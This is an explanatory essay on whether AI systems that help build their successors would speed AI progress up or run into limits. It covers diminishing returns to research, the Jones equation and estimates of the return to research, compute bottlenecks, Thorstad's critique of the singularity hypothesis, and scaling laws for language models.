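# Diminishing returns, physical limits and human direction as bounds on AI that improves AI

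## What is the feedback loop, and what would count as a limit on it?

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and search for better ways to train models, and each better model can take on more of that work. Researchers call this a feedback loop. Some expect it to speed up on its own until AI progress far outpaces anything human researchers could manage. Others expect it to reach a limit first: ideas that get harder to find; shortages of chips, electricity, money or data; experiments that can't be sped up; the laws of physics; or work that only people can do.

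The case for a runaway loop dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Toby Ord points out in a 2026 essay on the mathematics of such explosions that Good's argument depends on an unargued assumption that the step repeats, with each machine building a better one.

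Even if the step repeats, each improvement may be smaller than the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better at design, the successor manages a further 5 per cent, the next one 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine outdoes its designer and people do none of the work, but no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good therefore also had to assume that the machines' skill at research grows at least as fast as the remaining problems get harder. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated a similar premise, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This is an empirical claim and could be false. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) conclude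 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI systems could replace every human researcher and progress could still fail to accelerate, because ideas become harder to find or because the loop stalls for lack of some other input.

### One round of the loop

Inside an AI company, a round starts with a person choosing a problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a researcher giving a goal to Claude, the company's AI model, which then writes the code, launches the experiment, reads the result and tries again. One of Anthropic's tests is a small version of this cycle. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats.

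The engineering work looks similar. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days.

Some experiments produce a better training method, which the company uses in its next big training run. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that such a run takes about three months. The new model then replaces the old one as research assistant, so the next round of experiments starts with a better assistant.

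People still choose which problems matter, decide which results to trust and abandon approaches that lead nowhere. OpenAI describes a similar division of work between people and AI. In September 2026 it said it had an automated "research intern", which, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, means a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's larger aim, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), is an automated AI researcher.

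### Measuring the parts

The feedback loop requires computing power, or compute, which AI companies use in three ways. Training compute goes into the long final run that produces a model for release. Experiment compute goes into earlier trials, such as testing a new method on a small model to find out whether it is worth using in a large one. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or for the company's own research. For example, a thousand copies of Claude debugging code at once use a great deal of inference compute but no training compute. All three uses draw on much the same stock of chips, so a company that runs more AI systems as researchers has fewer chips left for their experiments.

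Algorithmic efficiency measures how much compute better methods save. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute needed doubles the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple version of this measure, based on the training time needed to match the basic prediction error of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is a gain of about two and a half times a year.

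Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Davidson and colleagues put annual growth at 4.2-fold for physical training compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. Together these make a little over twelvefold, which they round to roughly ten. Multiplying the two assumes that a better algorithm helps a small model as much as a huge one, though there is evidence against this.

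Ability is harder to measure than efficiency. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A point on the index has no everyday meaning, but comparing models gives a rough sense of scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues imply that each tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to a gain of about 15 points.

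METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, instead measures a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the model may finish much sooner. By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours two years later. Both measures have flaws, and neither directly shows how fast research is going.

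Economists connect these quantities using elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. If a company hires one per cent more researchers and finds improvements 0.5 per cent faster, the elasticity is 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a loop, so one low elasticity is enough to weaken the whole loop, even when the others are high. In a made-up example, one per cent more algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.8 per cent more capable, and one per cent more capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent. The loop then returns 0.4 per cent for each per cent that goes in. If the labs run short of chips for testing ideas and the second figure drops to 0.1, the loop returns only 0.08 per cent.

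### Loops with and without new chips

A round like the one above could happen on a fixed stock of chips. In this software-only loop, AI systems find better algorithms, which yield better AI systems without anyone having to build new hardware. This loop has the shortest delays, and Davidson and colleagues expect companies to automate it first.

They also describe two slower loops. In the first, AI systems could take over the research at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the other firms behind advanced chips, so that the same factories make better chips. New designs take time to reach production, and at recent growth rates the industry would need about a year to make as many chips as it has already made. In the second, AI systems and robots could build and run the factories themselves, which would increase the number of chips, but a new factory takes years to build.

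In another feedback loop, a better model brings in more revenue, which the company spends on more chips and data to build a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening within individual firms, though they add that AI companies get most of the money they spend from investors, not sales.

A limit on one loop may therefore leave another running. If improving software requires ever more chips for experiments, the software-only loop fades, while a loop that also produces chips continues at the pace of the chip industry. Davidson and colleagues sketch a "bumpy" course in which software quickly improves by a factor of about a thousand before its progress slows. Improvements in chips and factories follow, slowly at first and very fast by the end.

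### Ceiling, speed cap, weak feedback

People who say that the loop must hit a limit can mean different things. They may mean a ceiling on how good AI systems can get. For example, if a program already uses half of what a chip can do, even the best rewrite will only double its speed. They may also mean a cap on how fast systems improve. If every round needs a three-month training run, there are at most four rounds a year. Or they may mean that the feedback is too weak to make progress accelerate. In that case, AI still speeds up research, but each doubling takes longer than the one before unless somebody adds more people or chips.

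The third is the least intuitive, because a loop in which every gain feeds the next may still not speed up. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) write in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that progress accelerates only if doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles the output. Their example of a loop that met this condition is the human population, because more people meant more farmers and also more ideas about farming. In their rounded figures, the population took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million and 660 years to double again, and the next three doublings took 140, 60 and 40 years.

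Population growth has since slowed, and Davidson and colleagues expect any accelerating process to do the same, following an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens. The existence of a ceiling, which hardly anyone disputes, is therefore a poor argument against acceleration. Ord makes a similar point about models in which capability becomes infinite on a particular date. He doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, but the models could still describe a very large rise before they stop being accurate.

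A loop can also matter without accelerating. Suppose automation makes AI research ten times faster, with no further speedup after that. Each calendar year would then bring a decade of progress at the old pace. If algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year, it would rise by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, in twelve months, unless it reached a ceiling first. The table compares this steady case with two others, all using invented numbers, and measures total progress in years at the old pace.

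| Speed-up over the old pace | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, steady | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Tenfold at first, halving every year | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| Twofold at first, doubling every year | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 62 |

The accelerating loop does not overtake the steady one until the fifth year. The fading loop never reaches 20 years' worth of progress, but it produces 15 years' worth in the first two, which would still be fast for anyone who had to adapt to it. When the feedback is weak and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed, growth slows as in the middle row, so keeping up a steady tenfold pace requires a continuing supply of outside inputs.

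### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Much of the public argument uses the term "recursive self-improvement", which has at least three meanings. In a research note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill identify who uses each one. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Anthropic uses it to mean full autonomy, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

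Ord deliberately uses the widest sense, which includes cases where humans do nearly all the work or where the gains soon fade. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has used the term both ways. Cunningham quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI labs.

Whether AI is already improving itself recursively therefore depends on the definition. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. That is recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense, but Anthropic says it has not yet reached recursive self-improvement in its own sense. Nor does the figure show whether growth is faster than exponential. In principle, autonomy and acceleration can also occur without each other. The machines that improved by 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent were fully autonomous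 but improved very little overall. A lab's progress could accelerate, at least for a time, even if its staff still picked every problem, provided that AI help with everything else grew quickly enough.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term for technical purposes and test for something narrower, self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. AI companies have been adding both rapidly, so a run of ever better models is weak evidence of such acceleration by itself, since the extra chips may explain it. Which inputs count as outside depends on the loop. In the software-only loop, every new chip is an outside input, but in the loop through revenue, chips bought with a model's earnings are part of the feedback.

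A loop can also pass this test one year and fail it the next. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and describe how it could happen. Suppose training a model takes two processes, each using half the compute, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Progress looks rapid while the compute needed for that process falls towards zero. Once that process needs almost no compute, the total has fallen by about half, and it cannot fall much further until somebody improves the other process.

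## Do new ideas in AI get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers?

A company that automates its AI research can run more AI researchers each time it makes them more efficient. If a better algorithm halves the computing power each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many. But the company can't discover that algorithm again, and the next improvement will probably take more work to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

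*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, uses a toy example to show how progress could slow down or speed up. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, the three doublings last two months, three months and four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last, the first three last two months, one and a half months and a little over one month. In this second case, the toy model fits infinitely many doublings into eight months.

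Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The tipping point comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce also doubles each time.

### The Jones equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research effort turns into better technology, and economists still use versions of it. A simple form is:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and L is the amount of research labour. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, L^λ · A^(−β).

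The exponent λ (lambda) describes duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them pursue the same idea or spend time coordinating. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind among human researchers. AI systems that do research may have the same problem. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, argues that a group of AI agents can need more total work for a task than a single system with the same combined resources, partly because organising the group takes work.

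The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of fixed size can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve.

If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, so A can replace L in the equation. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ · A^(−β), or A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call r the return to research. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1 and slows if r is below 1. When λ is 1, r is also the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

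Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If λ = 1 and r = 0.7, then β is about 1.43, and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. If the first takes 30 days, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency has then risen 32-fold in about 300 days, but the sixth doubling will take more than four months.

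With r = 1.5, β is about 0.67 and each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a finite time, 1/(1 − 0.79) or about 4.85 times the first doubling (using the unrounded factor). If the first doubling takes 30 days, modelled efficiency becomes infinite after about 145 days. In reality, r must fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given stock of chips can support.

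Duplicated effort affects speed even when r stays the same. If r is still 1.5 but λ is 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes just over nine times as long as the first.

The condition also assumes that research labour rises in proportion to A. That holds if A measures how many AI researchers of a given quality a company can run on a fixed number of chips. But most data on AI progress measure the compute needed to train a model, and halving that compute doesn't automatically double the number of researchers the same chips can run.

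### Harder ideas in other fields

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). For about half a century, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled roughly every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. By that measure, productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year in chip research and about 5 per cent a year in crop-yield research, and it declined in more than 85 per cent of the firms they examined. For the whole US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth slowed a little, so research productivity fell by a factor of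 41. Most of that fall reflects the 23-fold rise in research effort, because the measure divides growth by effort. Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

These findings are strong evidence that β is above zero, so a research team of fixed size cannot sustain exponential growth. But the team in a software-only loop would grow, and the loop would fade only if β were larger than λ. The chip figures suggest that β is smaller. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of chip researchers doubled a little over four times, while chip density, at one doubling every two years, doubled about 21 times, so r is roughly 5. Forethought reports similar values for the falling cost of computing power, about 7 for hardware in general and about 5 for graphics processors, the chips that most AI systems run on, though it thinks both may be somewhat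 too high. So in the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, a workforce that doubled with every doubling of chip density would have far more than offset the rising difficulty.

For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of only about 0.3. The value of r depends on what counts as a doubling, so the two numbers are not rival forecasts for AI. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip is very different from doubling a country's productivity. For the feedback loop, the relevant doubling is in the amount of research that the AI systems can do.

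Clancy reviewed the debate over such findings in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and saw considerable consensus about what the data show, but less about the cause. Erdil and colleagues refitted the Jones equation to the US figures and could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. Researcher numbers and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. If the measure of effort is wrong, the value of r calculated from it is of little use.

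### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues had better data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day between 2013 and 2024, and output by algorithmic efficiency, which they worked out from the program's rating. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent. Dividing efficiency growth by testing growth gives an r of 2.4, but a fuller statistical fit gives only about 0.83. If Stockfish did its own research, its progress would speed up with an r of 2.4 but slow down with an r of 0.83.

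The simple division works only once research effort and output are both growing exponentially at steady rates. Many estimates of r for AI use it anyway, because the full fit needs detailed data that nobody has.

The Stockfish fit also puts λ at about 0.39, which implies heavy duplication. At that value, a thousandfold increase in testing would speed up progress only about 15-fold, even if ideas got no harder to find.

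The table gives the central estimates of r from Erdil and colleagues. The ranges are 90 per cent intervals.

| Field | Period | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 1948–2014 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if research effort matters at all |
| Stockfish chess program | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
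| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Linear programming is a method for finding the best solution under constraints, and SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice an AI system needs to learn a task. For each of the last four rows, Erdil and colleagues had a single observation, the average speed of progress over the whole period. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. The whole interval lies above 1 only for SAT solvers.

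All the software estimates share a further problem. Faster computers may have helped researchers find better algorithms, in which case counting authors leaves out part of the input and overstates r. Research effort may also follow success, since people tend to join a field when it looks promising. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

### An estimate for AI

Forethought uses these results to estimate r for AI software. It gives most weight to the figure of about 1.4 for computer vision, a field it considers more relevant to the most advanced AI than the other software fields. It also cites preliminary work by Epoch AI that suggests a value at least as high for language models. As a rough check, it looks at algorithms of all kinds. Their median efficiency on large problems rose by 28 per cent a year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew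 by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, which Forethought advises taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

Forethought then adjusts r upward twice, each time by as much as a factor of two. The first adjustment is for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as fine-tuning a finished model or making it produce text faster. The second is for new abilities, which measures of efficiency don't fully capture. For example, ChatGPT was much more useful in conversation than the model behind it, but that improvement is hard to express as a reduction in compute. After these adjustments, Forethought puts r at roughly 1 to 4.

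All of this evidence comes from years when computing power was growing fast. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers could no longer count on running more and larger experiments. They would also lose a source of easy discoveries, because each increase in scale has let people try algorithms that only work at that scale. Forethought therefore lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2. This correction is a judgement, as are the two upward adjustments.

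The new range is consistent with very different futures. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes one month and λ is 1. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so efficiency rises eightfold in seven months and the next doubling takes eight more. If r is 2, efficiency in the model becomes infinite in under three and a half months. The estimate gives good reason to take acceleration seriously, but it can't show whether it would happen.

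More recent data haven't narrowed the range much. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort both triple each year, which puts r at almost exactly 1. They also list an estimate that includes every kind of software progress, in which efficiency improves tenfold a year. The same division then gives an r of about 2.1.

The size of the first AI workforce is also uncertain. Forethought calculates that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to do all the work of an AI researcher might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Later efficiency gains would shrink this handicap, so it would delay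 a large workforce but not necessarily prevent one.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with people who expect acceleration. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he divides the idea of an intelligence explosion into three claims: that general intelligence exists and machines can have it, that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate, and that this will continue until machines are so far ahead that human history changes course. For the sake of argument, he grants the first claim and the possibility that machines will come close to human intelligence. He disputes the growth that the other two claims require.

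Thorstad points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which most people wouldn't call an explosion. Advocates therefore tend to assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, as happens when r is above 1. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and says they need correspondingly strong evidence. Showing that hyperbolic growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations favour it, would not be enough.

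For Thorstad, the acceleration must also continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, so evidence that AI progress is accelerating now would not be enough. The acceleration in human population growth did not last, though a well-known model in 1960 projected it forward to an infinite population in 2026.

Thorstad expects a slowdown because ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish near the surface are caught first, leaving the deeper, warier ones. Besides the chip figures, he cites drug development. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it yielded fewer than one. He sees no sign that improving AI will be an exception.

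Chalmers's earlier defence depends on his proportionality thesis, which ties the capacity to design intelligent systems to intelligence itself. The thesis is too vague to answer Thorstad, because "capacity" could refer to two different things in the Jones equation. If it means research labour, the thesis already holds in the model above, since L rises in step with A, and growth still fades whenever r is below 1. If it means the speed at which better systems appear, the thesis assumes that r is at least 1, which is the point in dispute.

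A better reply to Thorstad is that the AI workforce can grow faster than ideas get harder to find. The pond argument shows that one person takes longer to catch each fish, but not what happens if every few fish caught let another person join in. In chip research, the added effort was enough to keep exponential growth going for decades. Thorstad calls the growth in that effort astronomical and unsustainable. That is a fair objection to an industry that must hire people, but AI researchers whose numbers grow with each improvement are a different case. The reply is weaker against his demand that the growth last, because nobody can measure r for algorithms that don't yet exist. Forethought accepts that r will eventually fall below 1, and argues only that the limits of software are unlikely to lie just above human ability, since nothing suggests that humans are the most intelligent beings possible.

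Sunehag describes another way progress can accelerate while ideas get harder to find. Printing and digital networks let more people contribute and saved them from repeating each other's work, so knowledge could grow faster even though each advance took more effort. AI companies may now be doing something similar, as machines take over work from people and each improvement takes more computation in total. But this acceleration needs a growing supply of computing power or people. A fixed stock of chips can do only a fixed amount of computation per month, so an improvement that needs twice as much computation takes twice as long.

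### Growth spurts

So far r has been a single number for all of AI software. In a growth spurt, AI systems improve one part quickly until another part limits the whole. For two processes whose compute costs add up, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, Cunningham and colleagues derive the overall efficiency A from:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, which makes A equal to 1. If AI systems improve the second process tenfold and leave the first alone, A rises to about 1.8. Another tenfold improvement raises A to about 1.98, and no further work on the second process can raise A above 2. A gain of 1 per cent in A₂ raises A by 0.5 per cent at the start, 0.09 per cent after the first tenfold improvement and 0.01 per cent after the second. The feedback almost disappears, even if ideas for improving the second process remain as easy to find as before.

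A spurt can also end because the part that AI systems are improving nears the limit of how far it can improve, though some algorithms have already improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster. They expect less help with designing new model architectures, where testing an idea takes far more resources. If they are right, early measurements of AI-driven progress could overstate the long-run trend, because they would mostly cover the easy parts.

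One spurt of progress can follow another. In 2020 Stockfish's developers gave the program a small neural network for judging positions, and its efficiency jumped after years of gradual gains. Sunehag expects progress in general to follow this pattern, with a new method developing slowly, then spreading and bringing rapid gains, then running out of opportunities until another method arrives.

Across the whole economy, it has taken more and more research to keep growth at about the same rate, even though new technologies kept arriving, as electric power followed steam and the semiconductor followed the combustion engine. Bloom and colleagues considered a similar possibility, that new technologies keep research productivity constant overall even if each one eventually stops improving. In that case, 23 times as many researchers should have brought much faster growth, which didn't happen.

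## Does each increase in computing power buy less improvement than the last?

Better algorithms and extra chips both raise effective compute, so how much an algorithmic improvement adds to the feedback loop depends on how much capability models gain from extra effective compute. If each doubling of effective compute added less capability than the last, AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms at a steady rate while their models improved more and more slowly.

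### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its training compute, its size and the amount of training text. Language models learn by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The error, called the loss, is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. A model with a loss of 2 is about as uncertain as someone choosing between seven equally likely tokens.

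Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. When they spent each compute budget in the best way, the loss L fell smoothly as compute C rose:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

With an exponent this small, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by 11 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, but noted that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

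Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that includes a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less text.

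The two papers differ on how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, so dividing compute better between model size and text was itself a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

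Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the earlier paper's small models and partly to its training schedule, which made shorter runs look less effective than they could have been. Later researchers found that the two teams had also counted parameters differently. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites one analysis in which counting the parameters that represent individual tokens raised the exponent for model size from 0.135 to 0.366.

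### What it costs to halve the error

With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. In the 2022 formula, the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)) if a company divides its compute, C, optimally between model size and training text. The fitted values α = 0.339 and β = 0.285 make the exponent about −0.155, so halving this part of the loss takes about 88 times as much compute.

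The million-fold figure is the increase in compute needed to halve the whole loss, while the 88-fold figure is the increase needed to halve only the part above the floor. Under the 2022 formula, no amount of compute could halve a good model's whole loss, because the floor already makes up more than half of it.

The second figure has also changed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of points on a published chart, then fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The reported values also implied that a model should learn from about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The corrected fit gives about 20, raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 and lowers the increase in compute needed to halve the excess to about 49-fold.

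The table uses the corrected fit to calculate the loss for Chinchilla and for models trained with more compute.

| Training compute | Loss | Part above the floor | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 1.974 | 0.157 | |
| 10 times as much | 1.921 | 0.104 | 0.053 |
| 100 times | 1.886 | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 times | 1.863 | 0.046 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about a third of the remaining excess, so each absolute gain is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much computing power.

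The lower rows go far beyond the data, since the largest model in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. The fit is also sensitive to errors in the parameter counts. When Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately raised or lowered every model's count by up to 40 million, the estimated floor moved between about 1.57 and 1.90, and the exponent for model size between 0.20 and 0.48. If β keeps its corrected value, halving the excess then takes about 28 to 220 times the compute. These distortions were extreme, and the advice to increase model size and text together held under more plausible ones. But an exact figure for the compute needed to halve the excess deserves little trust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models, because the slope can differ from one range of compute to another.

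### From error to capability

In the table, a thousand times more compute lowers the loss by less than 6 per cent. The loss is an average over all tokens, and a token that decides whether a proof is correct counts no more than a comma, so a small fall in the average can correspond to a large gain in ability. The floor on the loss measures how unpredictable text is, not how capable a model can become. A model that also learns by solving problems could keep improving after its loss on text had stopped falling.

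Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but each covers only a narrow range of difficulty. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100 per cent on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI to get round this. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

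score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and the parameter a sets how steeply it rises for that benchmark. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities and difficulties together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The fit used no information about compute, so its capability scores could then be compared with training compute. The comparison used three families of Llama models from Meta, because models in the same family differ in size but share a training recipe. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so multiplying compute by a given factor added about the same number of points each time.

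The earlier figure of about 15 points per tenfold increase in compute comes from a slope of about 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase, which Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's work. At that rate, if a training run costs $100 million, a model 15 points better would cost $1 billion and one 30 points better would cost $10 billion, unless chips or algorithms improved. Each extra point raises the cost by about 17 per cent.

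The Llama results suggest a lower slope. Epoch AI scaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. On that scale, the average slope that Ho and colleagues found is equivalent to only about 9 points per tenfold increase, and the three families range from about 7 to 11. Scores that Epoch AI published in 2026 are no more consistent. The largest Llama 2 model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 15 points higher, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has about 50 times as many as the smallest and scores less than 14 points higher.

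The Llama 3.1 scores may also show falling returns, even on this scale. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added about 10 points, while going from 70 billion to 405 billion added only 3.5. The second increase was proportionally smaller, but even after adjusting for that, the gain was less than half as large. The uncertainty ranges for the two larger models overlap, so the slowdown may not be real. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues say there is little data on the training compute of newer ones.

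A lower slope would not necessarily weaken the feedback loop. Ho and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress as the part of the rise in capability that extra compute can't explain. If extra compute adds fewer points, better algorithms must have contributed more. The compute needed for a given capability fell about fourfold a year with the Llama 2 slope and about 20-fold a year with the lower Llama 3.1 slope. But the points that better algorithms added each year vary much less, from about 6 to 10.

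### Is this poor value?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord argued that people have mistaken a reliable trend for an efficient one. Loss falls predictably over a huge range of compute, but halving it takes a million times as much compute. On his view, AI has improved so much because companies have increased their spending enormously, which they can't do forever.

Sinha and colleagues reply in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that small gains on each step of a task can make a large difference to the whole. Suppose a task has many steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability p. The number of steps at which it still succeeds half the time is:

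H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model must get every step of a task right and its errors are independent, 99 per cent accuracy per step gives it an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, that length rises to about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, but the model could complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

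To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so they only had to carry out a long series of simple steps. Larger models carried out many more steps correctly, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. Models made more mistakes once the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes, so accuracy was not constant, although the formula assumes it is. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this problem.

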